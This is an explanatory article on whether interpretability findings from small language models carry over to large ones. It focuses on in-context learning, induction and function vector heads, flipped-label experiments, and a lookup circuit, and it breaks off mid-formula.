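# When larger language models work differently from small ones, and what that does to explanations built on small models

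## What does it mean for a mechanism to change as a model grows?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Most of its detailed results come from small language models. Researchers identify the process behind some behaviour in a small model, and often expect the same explanation to hold in models hundreds or thousands of times larger. Sometimes it does, but in other cases the larger model seems to produce the behaviour differently and the explanation no longer fits.

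A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, or scale, is how many of them it has. The smallest model in Pythia, a suite of open models that researchers often use to compare sizes, has 14 million parameters, while the largest version of Google's PaLM has 540 billion. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of text (about 300 billion tokens for Pythia), which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, for example on instructions or human feedback, so that it works as an assistant. For in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples (demonstrations) in the prompt, and the model continues from them with its parameters unchanged.

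### One behaviour, two mechanisms

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) illustrates in-context learning with a prompt that labels the film review "I hate this movie" as "negative" and "This movie is great" as "positive", then leaves the label for "I like this movie" blank. Two models could both fill in "positive" in different ways. One could recognise from the label words that the question is about sentiment, and answer from what it learned about the word "positive" in pretraining, without using the pairing of reviews with labels. The other could copy the prompt's pattern of which sort of review gets which label, without using what the label words mean. The two models would have the same behaviour, which is what a model outputs on a defined set of inputs, but different mechanisms, which are the internal processes that produce the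 behaviour.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call answering from prior knowledge "task recognition" and picking up the mapping from the prompt "task learning". They built prompts to pull the two apart. If the demonstrations carry random labels, there is no mapping to learn, so any success above chance comes from recognition. If arbitrary symbols replace the label words, there is no meaning to recognise, and success requires learning. Across 16 classification datasets and three model families, scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew, while scores with symbols climbed. (Exchanging the two labels, so that praise carries "negative", sets the processes directly against each other; the next section is about that experiment.)

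As Pan and colleagues note, real models mix the two processes, and prompts like these don't show what happens inside the model. A model that handles arbitrary symbols might be learning a new mapping, or it might be matching the pattern to a concept it already learned in pretraining, which would arguably be a more advanced form of recognition.

### Heads, circuits and interventions

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The numbers these components pass along during a run are the model's activations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines Pythia models ranging from 48 attention heads in the smallest to 1,024 in the largest.

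The best-understood kind of attention head is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position a record of the preceding token. The induction head searches those records for the current token.

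On the film prompt, an induction head at the final colon attends to the words that followed the earlier colons, both "negative" and "positive". It can therefore supply the candidate labels without determining which one is right. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap far more with task recognition heads than with task learning heads. This is evidence against explaining the pattern-copying model in the example by induction heads alone.

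A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour. For example, the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers run the model on that sentence, but replace the activations outside the proposed circuit with activations from a version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit accounts for the behaviour. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections.

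Two basic tools underlie this work. Ablation disables a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what goes wrong. Activation patching is more selective, because it copies an internal value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the steps:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
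2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If it changes, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the kind of question, stays fixed.

Patching a good activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Some models also have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. McGrath and colleagues, whom Heimersheim and Nanda cite, found that the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A head may therefore be important even if ablating it does little damage.

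Researchers work on small models partly because the more accurate methods need a number of runs that grows with the size of the model. Small models are also simple enough to understand almost completely; the group behind the induction-head work had earlier given a near-complete account of models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Researchers hope that such accounts will transfer to larger models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes this as a reduction. If a small model and a large one are shown to run the same algorithm, an analysis of the small model also interprets the large one. Matching outputs would be weaker evidence, because they cover only the inputs that were tested, while a known algorithm also makes predictions about other inputs. The induction rule, for instance, works whatever the two tokens are, so a researcher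 can predict what it will do with a pair that never occurred in training. The later discussion of testbeds considers how much of that confidence carries over to a larger model.

### Four things "the mechanism changed" can mean

Saying that a mechanism changed requires a standard for when it is the same. Head 2 of layer 4 in one model has no natural counterpart in another, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they form during training, how they connect to other parts, and which region of weight space they occupy. Trott treats function as the minimum. Judged by function, a mechanism can change in four ways, which differ greatly in how much they damage an explanation.

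The mildest change is relocation, in which the same algorithm runs in different components. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines how models link a displaced word to its gap in sentences such as "What did she buy?". Models with more layers did this in earlier layers, but models of each size used a shared, localised mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found much the same for the John-and-Mary task in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although circuits tended to need more components as models grew. An explanation built on a small model still holds after relocation, but researchers have to find the relevant heads again in the larger model.

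Reweighting keeps the same parts but shifts their relative strength. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task shown in the demonstrations. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, ablating either kind did similar harm to accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads, once the experimenters spared the strongest function vector heads. The claim that both kinds contribute needs only new measurements. But reweighting can break an explanation if it goes far enough, as with the claim that induction heads drive this behaviour, which was tolerable at 70 million parameters and is wrong at several billion.

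In replacement, one part of a model takes over a job from another and does it differently. The old explanation then fails, because the process it describes no longer produces the behaviour. The clearest examples come from changes during training, so they are only suggestive about the effect of size. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, but never the reverse. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks that first solved a pattern task from simple token statistics. Long after their accuracy had levelled off, the networks developed a mechanism that represented the rule.

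The remaining possibility is addition, where the larger model has a part that smaller ones lack. Induction heads are an example. Olsson and colleagues report that they form in attention-only models with two layers but never in models with one, as expected, since the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Studying one-layer models could therefore not have revealed them. If the behaviour comes to depend on the new part, the small-model explanation fails, but an added part doesn't always have this effect. Tigges and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models use heads that detect duplicate names in the John-and-Mary task and the 160-million-parameter model does not, but that the overall algorithm is otherwise alike.

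### Evidence that suggests a change and evidence that shows one

Behavioural evidence describes how models' outputs change as the models get larger, such as whether accuracy rises or falls. It can rule out some mechanisms. For example, a model that labels reviews correctly with arbitrary symbols cannot be relying on what the symbols mean. But behavioural evidence rarely identifies a single mechanism, and equal scores are very weak evidence that two models work the same way. Sun and Toneva wrote six different algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned these into 600 small transformers, and every one scored above 96%.

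Li and Webb show the same thing in networks that learned their own solutions. The networks had the same architecture and size and differed only in their training data. Each prompt gave one example of a pattern, ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and then the first two tokens of a new sequence for the network to complete. In some training sets, any token could play either role. In others, each token appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could memorise the roles instead of learning the rule. All the networks scored near the ceiling on test prompts of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then intervened at the third token of the example, subtracting the average activation for one role and adding the average for the other. If a network represents the rule, this should switch its answer to the one the opposite pattern would give. The answer switched in 98% of trials for networks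 trained with free roles, and in almost none for networks trained with fixed ones.

Looking at a head's attention pattern, or decoding information from the activations, shows what is present in a model but not what the model uses. *What Would Falsify It?* includes a September 2026 comparison of two Llama models of the same generation. A cue in the prompt changed the answer 63.8% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model and 29.7% of the time in the 1-billion-parameter one, yet the cue was almost equally easy to decode from both. Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones. The evidence is therefore weaker for the large models, where one would want to know whether the mechanism had changed.

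Causal evidence is also limited to the prompts that researchers tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a single model can rely on different mechanisms for different wordings of the John-and-Mary task. Researchers comparing two model sizes therefore have to use the same prompts for both, or they may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of scale.

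### Why size is hard to isolate

A model's mechanisms depend on its architecture, training data and random initial parameter values, and post-training can alter them again. Models from different families usually differ in several of these at once, so a difference between their mechanisms may not be due to size. For example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and Pythia-2.8B use different circuits for the John-and-Mary task. But earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while the Pythia models share another at every size examined. On Sun and Toneva's own measure of similarity, where 1 means that two models cannot be distinguished by their internal representations, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

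Comparing models from different families can reverse the apparent effect of size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads had to be disabled before a model lost 80% of its ability to continue repeated sequences. The count rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B, so the circuit spread out with size within that family. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B took only 6, so comparing it with Pythia-1.4B would suggest that circuits become more concentrated as models grow. Venkatesh attributes the gap to Qwen's attention design, in which groups of heads share some components, but concedes that the two families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. The sharing may also affect the count, since disabling a shared component disrupts every head that uses it.

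Post-training adds another difference, which is often undocumented. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, declined to treat OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT as a before-and-after pair because they could not establish that the base models were the same. Their PaLM models allow a much better comparison because the three sizes share training data and procedure. Even at a fixed size, instruction tuning changed how much these models followed the prompt rather than a label's ordinary meaning.

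Even within one model family, "size" can mean several things, including parameter count and depth, and these don't always increase together. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers (16 versus 24). In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, which have the same number of layers, gave similar results, so the shift to earlier layers seems to follow depth rather than parameter count. Two models are also weak evidence for any trend. For that reason, *What Would Falsify It?* describes the difference in its Llama comparison as associated with size and doesn't call it an effect of scale.

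## Do larger models follow examples that contradict what words mean?

In 2022 the best evidence suggested that it hardly mattered whether the labels in a prompt were correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 demonstrations to six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. (The paper counts 12 models because it used each one in two ways, to predict the label from the input and the input from the label.) Even demonstrations whose labels were always wrong led to better scores than no demonstrations. With these labels, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score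 fell by nearly 10 points.

Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Swapping the example inputs for unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are available, what the inputs look like and how to lay out an answer. The connection between input and label would then come from the semantic prior, the model's learned expectation about what a label word means.

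Random labels are a weak test of that last step, though. In a two-label task, about half are still correct, and the labels follow no rule that a model could use instead of its prior. A model would therefore do well whether it can only use its prior or just falls back on it when the prompt is uninformative.

### Flipping the labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues ran a harder test on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, which makes 32 for a two-class task, and they scored each model on 100 test items per dataset. They compared three settings:

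- With regular labels, the prior and the demonstrations both lead to the right answer.
- With flipped labels, the demonstrations exchange the two labels, so the prior and the demonstrations lead to opposite answers.
- With unrelated labels, "foo" and "bar" replace "negative" and "positive", so the model has to learn the mapping, as with the arbitrary symbols of Pan and colleagues.

In the flipped setting, the test items kept their ordinary answers. A model that ignores the demonstrations should therefore score as well as usual, and a model that guesses should score 50%. A model that follows the demonstrations will call praise "negative", which counts as an error, so its accuracy should fall below 50%. For example, a model that scored 80% with regular labels would score 20% if it swapped every answer. A model that scores near 50% might be guessing, or it might be following the demonstrations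 on some items and its prior on others. Only a score well below 50% shows that the demonstrations have overridden the prior.

The experimenters flipped the labels in steps, from none to all. Flipping half is the same as assigning two labels at random, so the 2022 experiment had in effect tested the halfway point. The models' results diverged once more than half the labels were flipped. The accuracy of InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped, and PaLM models got as low as 31%. Small models stayed roughly flat and often never fell below 50%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance at any size.

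Larger models also did better when the labels were words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance with these labels, while PaLM-540B was well above it. On the hate-speech dataset ETHOS, the jump came at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On easier tasks, such as classifying the film reviews in SST-2, even small models beat chance. The size at which models begin to learn mappings from a prompt therefore depends on the task.

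At least some small models that ignore flipped labels can still learn a new mapping. The mid-sized InstructGPT model text-curie-001 scored 94% on SST-2 when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but it scored 74 points lower at following flipped labels on the same reviews. It could learn a mapping from 32 examples, but not one that contradicted the label words. Wei and colleagues found the biggest gaps between these two tests in medium-sized models. The smallest models often failed both tests, and the largest did fairly well on both.

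The prior also seems to matter more for some tasks than others. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of every model in every family, including the small ones. The experimenters could not explain this. Perhaps the prior is weaker for "subjective" and "objective" than for "positive" and "negative", so the demonstrations would have less to override, but nobody tested that.

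### A 175-billion-parameter "small" model

The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as PaLM-62B, but its accuracy fell only to about chance when all the labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues class every GPT-3 model as "small" because all of them behaved alike. "Small" therefore partly describes the behaviour that size was supposed to explain.

GPT-3's result may also be due to its inability to do some of the tasks. On two of the datasets, the largest GPT-3 was at chance even with regular labels, whereas the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. A model that can't do a task can't get it systematically wrong, so those datasets pull GPT-3's average towards 50% however it responds to the labels.

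The other OpenAI families are hard to use as evidence about size because OpenAI had not published the models' sizes. The experimenters assumed that each family ran from smaller to larger. With unrelated labels, Codex's accuracy on both RTE and ETHOS rose from about chance with code-davinci-001 to over 80% with code-davinci-002. But these are successive versions of a model and may differ in training as much as in size.

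That leaves the three PaLM models, which differ only in size. They are good evidence that size matters for flipped labels, but there are only three of them. But in another of the paper's tests, the models saw lists of numbers that a hidden linear rule sorted into two classes, and had to classify a new list. As the lists grew longer, PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B, while the largest Codex model handled lists of 64 numbers. The experimenters inferred that some factor other than parameter count was helping Codex.

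Later work suggests the flipped-label trend is more general. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on base and chat models, with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 evaluation prompts per dataset. In both groups, flipped labels affected the larger models more.

Pan and colleagues' experiments help explain why the 2022 result differs from this trend. In small models with few examples, correct and random labels gave nearly the same score. The gap widened as models grew and as the prompt held more examples, because only the scores with correct labels improved. Most of the 2022 experiments used 16 examples and models of at most 13 billion parameters, where the gap is narrow. The 2022 result was accurate for those conditions but did not generalise to larger models with longer prompts.

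The two 2023 papers disagree about GPT-3. Pan and colleagues found that, with only 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter version scored as well with arbitrary characters as labels as it did with the correct labels. In the tests with "foo" and "bar", the same model often lost more accuracy than smaller versions did. The papers used different datasets, prompts and labels. Pan and colleagues mainly used digits, which worked better than symbols such as "@". Whether a model appears able to learn a mapping evidently depends on details like these, so a size threshold from one experiment shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

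### Same size, different training

Training can change the result even when size stays fixed, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the cleanest comparison. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and almost matched PaLM-62B, so instruction tuning had improved its ability to learn a mapping. But at every size, the tuned model was worse at following flipped labels. Wei and colleagues conclude that the tuning strengthened both the prior and the ability to learn from demonstrations, but the prior more. This is plausible because instruction-tuning data uses label words in their ordinary sense. The pattern doesn't hold for all post-training, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and overrode its prior more than any PaLM model did.

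Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), an overlapping group at Google, then tried to reverse the effect. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, with no instructions and with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels. A sentiment label might be a number, a string of characters or an unrelated word, and it varied from prompt to prompt. A model can do well in this training only by using the examples in the prompt. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

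They then tested the models on flipped labels in datasets that neither round of tuning had used. They flipped the test answers as well as the demonstrations, so a higher score means that a model followed the flipped labels more often. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion. This brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM or slightly above it. On average, the symbol-tuned models were still not significantly better than chance, although they clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets.

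Symbol tuning also took little compute, with a thousand steps on the smallest model taking about 16 minutes on 64 chips. When the prompt had no meaningful labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 62-billion-parameter one, by 58.2% to 57.0% with instructions and 52.8% to 50.5% without. On ordinary prompts, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model lost 6 to 7 points, while the larger models gained slightly. Still, brief tuning improved the ability to learn from prompts without meaningful labels as much as a nearly eightfold increase in size did. A small model's failure to follow the prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has too few parameters to do so.

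Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured task recognition and task learning at 17 points in the training of Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and of several other models. Between one checkpoint and the next, one ability often improved while the other got worse, in some models more than half the time. This trade-off was generally milder in larger Pythia models, though the 1-billion-parameter model was an exception. The researchers suggest that a larger network has room to develop both abilities separately, but this is a guess about the mechanism because they measured only accuracy.

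### An override rate that can only be zero

A more recent paper, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), appears to show that small models cannot follow flipped labels at all. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can refine how models of this size already interpret labels but cannot redefine the labels.

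The rate is zero by definition, because it counts only predictions that match both the true label and the label implied by the flipped demonstrations. For a positive review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped one is "negative", so no prediction can match both. A model would score zero whether it ignored the demonstrations, followed them perfectly or guessed.

The paper's accuracy figures are informative, because they use the same scoring as the original flipped-label test. These are the scores on SST-2, in per cent:

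| Model | 8 correct demonstrations | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
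| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the paper examines most closely, fell to 47.4%. With two labels, it therefore gave the flipped answer 52.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The base version fell to 37.4%, giving the flipped answer on more than 60% of the reviews. This partial override is much weaker than that of text-davinci-002, which fell to 22.5%, but it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model with a quarter as many demonstrations. As with PaLM, the instruction-tuned version was more resistant than the base version.

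In the three Gemma models, the effect of flipped demonstrations didn't increase steadily with size. Compared with correct demonstrations, they lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, the 4-billion model's by 9 and the 12-billion model's by 30. The largest model was the most affected, as expected from the earlier work, but the smallest was more affected than the middle one.

Krishna Kumar's broader claim has more support on tasks with more than two labels. In these tasks, the demonstrations shifted every label by one place. For example, world news became "sports" and sports became "business". On four-way news classification, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the shifted labels, which is less than guessing would give. The demonstrations disrupted the model's use of the old mapping, but it did not learn the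 new one. However, it saw only eight examples, which is very few for learning a rearrangement of four labels.

### More demonstrations

Most of the accuracies in the table were still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, the largest number tested. Eight may have been too few, as several experiments with longer prompts suggest.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave up to 32 demonstrations to seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, and the other four wholly or partly used a different architecture. They flipped labels consistently in both the demonstrations and the test items, across 16 datasets. All seven models did better with demonstrations than without, and the transformers gained most as the number of demonstrations grew. However, these gains are over a low starting point, because a model that relies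 on ordinary meanings will get most of the flipped answers wrong without demonstrations. An improvement shows that the demonstrations moved the model towards the flipped labels, but it might still follow the ordinary meanings more often than not.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports absolute scores for LLaMA and Falcon models. The models predicted flipped labels significantly better than chance, but they stopped improving as they saw more flipped examples, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm should keep improving. They learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones, and flipped labels more slowly still. Updating a model's weights may overcome this limit. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that on a yes/no task with the answers swapped, demonstrations alone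 did very badly and fine-tuning did much better.

Small models can also go against the meaning of words without learning any mapping from the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label. In one task, the models saw short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then had to label a description of a dog. All six models repeated the only label they had seen, and their accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. When the labels were instead a mixture of nonsense words, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

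A score below 50% is therefore evidence of a learned mapping only if copying can't produce it. The 2023 flipped-label experiment met this condition because its prompts contained equal numbers of each label. Krishna Kumar drew demonstrations at random, so on a dataset where one label is much more common, a model could fall below 50% by repeating the most frequent label in a flipped prompt. This may be why the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only 35.9% on ETHOS with flipped labels, and that possibility is a reason to give more weight to the film-review results.

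The most direct evidence about prompt length comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. Its main test model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored near chance on film reviews with flipped labels after eight demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrations rearranged the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. The model eventually gave the rearranged labels, but it needed many more examples than on the paper's main tasks, which asked it to answer questions as a given personality would.

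On those personality tasks, the model's answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing little with the first examples, then shifting quickly, then levelling off. A test with a fixed number of demonstrations can therefore make two models look different in kind when one has just not reached the steep part of its curve. Bigelow and colleagues also ran the personality tasks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which often switched after a few examples where smaller models needed more. They did not report results with flipped labels for the larger model. If the same pattern holds there, much of the contrast between large and small models at 32 demonstrations could come from how many examples each one needs, rather than from an ability that only large models have.

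## What inside the model makes larger ones follow flipped labels?

The flipped-label experiments record only what models output, so they don't show why larger models follow the demonstrations. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Zhenmei Shi and colleagues derived an answer from a model simple enough to solve with algebra. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) looked for one by intervening in real language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The algebra explains why larger models might be more sensitive to random label errors, but not why small models ignore a consistent swap of the labels. The interventions come closer to explaining this. They suggest that small and large models of one family have the same kinds of parts, but that the relative strength of those parts changes with size.

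### Larger models use more of the input

Shi and colleagues study a simplified form of in-context learning. Each input x is a list of numbers, and its label y is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. The model is a single attention head that uses its attention scores directly, without first converting them into proportions. Its prediction for a new input z is

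a · Uz, where a is the average of y times x over the demonstrations.

The average a measures how the labels vary with each part of the input, and training sets the matrix U. The rank of U, r, is the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use, and it is a proxy for the model's size.

Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i, from largest to smallest, and let tr D be the sum of the variances. If the training prompts contain N demonstrations, the best model of rank r gives direction i the strength

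vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + tr D) for i up to r, and vᵢ = 0 for every later direction.

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1, and N is 10. The variances sum to 5, so v₁ = 10/(11 × 4 + 5) = 0.204 and v₂ = 10/(11 × 1 + 5) = 0.625. A rank-2 model uses both directions. A rank-1 model sets v₂ to zero and behaves as if the second direction did not exist. It keeps the first because dropping that one would add about five times as much error. (v₁ is the smaller number only because it multiplies larger inputs. Multiplying each strength by its variance gives 0.82 and 0.63, which are the shares of the true weights that the model recovers on average.)

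The extra direction increases error when the labels don't depend on it. If the label equals the input's first coordinate, the one direction the rank-1 model uses is sufficient. The rank-2 model also estimates a weight for the second direction, and with only 16 demonstrations that estimate is rarely zero, the true value. The formulas give a mean squared error of 0.47 at rank 1 and 0.57 at rank 2. Adding random errors with a variance of 4 to the labels raises these to 0.63 and 0.83, so the gap doubles. The rank-2 model would have the advantage on a task that did depend on the second direction, because the rank-1 model could not use that direction.

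The paper proves a similar result for a transformer with several heads. The number of heads represents the model's size, and the label depends on whether two hidden features have the same sign. In the paper's example, the smaller model has four heads and the larger has eight, and half as much noise reaches the smaller model's prediction as the larger model's.

### Random errors are not a consistent exchange

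Shi and colleagues treat flipping more labels as adding more noise. But the noise in their regression theorem is random error that averages zero and is independent of the input. Flipping every label doesn't add this kind of noise, because the demonstrations still follow an exact rule, the reverse of the usual one.

In the regression model's prediction formula, labels enter only through the average a. If every label changes sign, so do a and the prediction, whatever U is. A rank-1 model therefore reverses its predictions just as fully as a rank-2 model. If a random fraction p of the labels is flipped, the average prediction is multiplied by 1 − 2p at every rank, and reaches zero when half are flipped. The regression model has no counterpart to the small PaLM models whose answers hardly changed. It has no semantic prior, because any set of weights is as likely in training as its exact opposite.

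The model with several heads, by contrast, ignores fully flipped labels, again at both sizes. Its heads come in pairs with opposite weight matrices and equal influence on the output. Changing the sign of every label swaps the roles of the two heads in each pair, so the output stays the same. Neither piece of mathematics therefore predicts the observed difference between small and large models on fully flipped prompts.

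The paper's evidence from real models doesn't close this gap. The paper repeats the flipped-label test, then adds an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measures attention in the last layer of two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model mainly linked the label to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model linked it to both the review and the added sentence. That fits the idea that larger models take in more of the input, but attention patterns don't show whether the added sentence affected the answer.

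Larger models also aren't more distractible in general. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters mostly became more robust to distracting text as they grew, with almost no difference between the two largest. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models were less robust when the distractors resembled instructions. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) finds both trends: larger models were better at resisting distractors in meaningful contexts, but more prone to copy words from semantically unrelated ones. The algebra may describe some of these cases, but it isn't a general law about size.

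### A lookup table inside the prompt

Gao and Gao began with three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt gives up to twelve labeled demonstrations, such as a complaint about cold soup labeled "bar" and a pleasant evening with friends labeled "foo", then ends with a new sentence and an arrow. The models answer by looking up the labels in the prompt. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference* (2024) had already proposed that models search for demonstrations similar to the new input and copy their labels. Gao and Gao identify which components do this and what triggers the search.

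An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. It then copies information from the positions that match, in the form of a third vector, the value. The lookup uses these as follows:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment, say) into the position of the label that follows it. That position now holds both the label and the class.
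2. At the final arrow, the model represents the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.
4. A signal called the gate controls whether the readers do this, depending on whether any label has appeared twice.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the label that came last.

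The experimenters scored each prompt by its margin, the natural log of the correct label's probability minus the natural log of the other label's, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

To show that the label positions store the label and the class separately, they patched activations between prompts that differed in one respect. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt and copied activations at the label positions into the original run. For the eight most selective readers in Qwen3-4B, copying only the values moved the margin by 2.16 nats towards the other answer, while copying only the keys moved it 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. Next they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one of the other class. This time copying the keys produced the effect (0.55 nats), and copying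 the values did not. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed almost nothing, so the readers use the sentence's class rather than its wording.

The reader heads work as a group. Disabling the strongest one alone caused a drop of 0.09 nats, while disabling twenty together caused a drop of 0.74. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had no real effect. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of reader heads to the small output of each one. No head directly adds more than about 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

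#### The gate and the brakes

A head's attention has to add up to one, even when the prompt holds nothing worth reading. These readers put their unused attention on the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. If n of k labels match the new sentence, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

n·e^L / (n·e^L + (k − n) + c + e^S),

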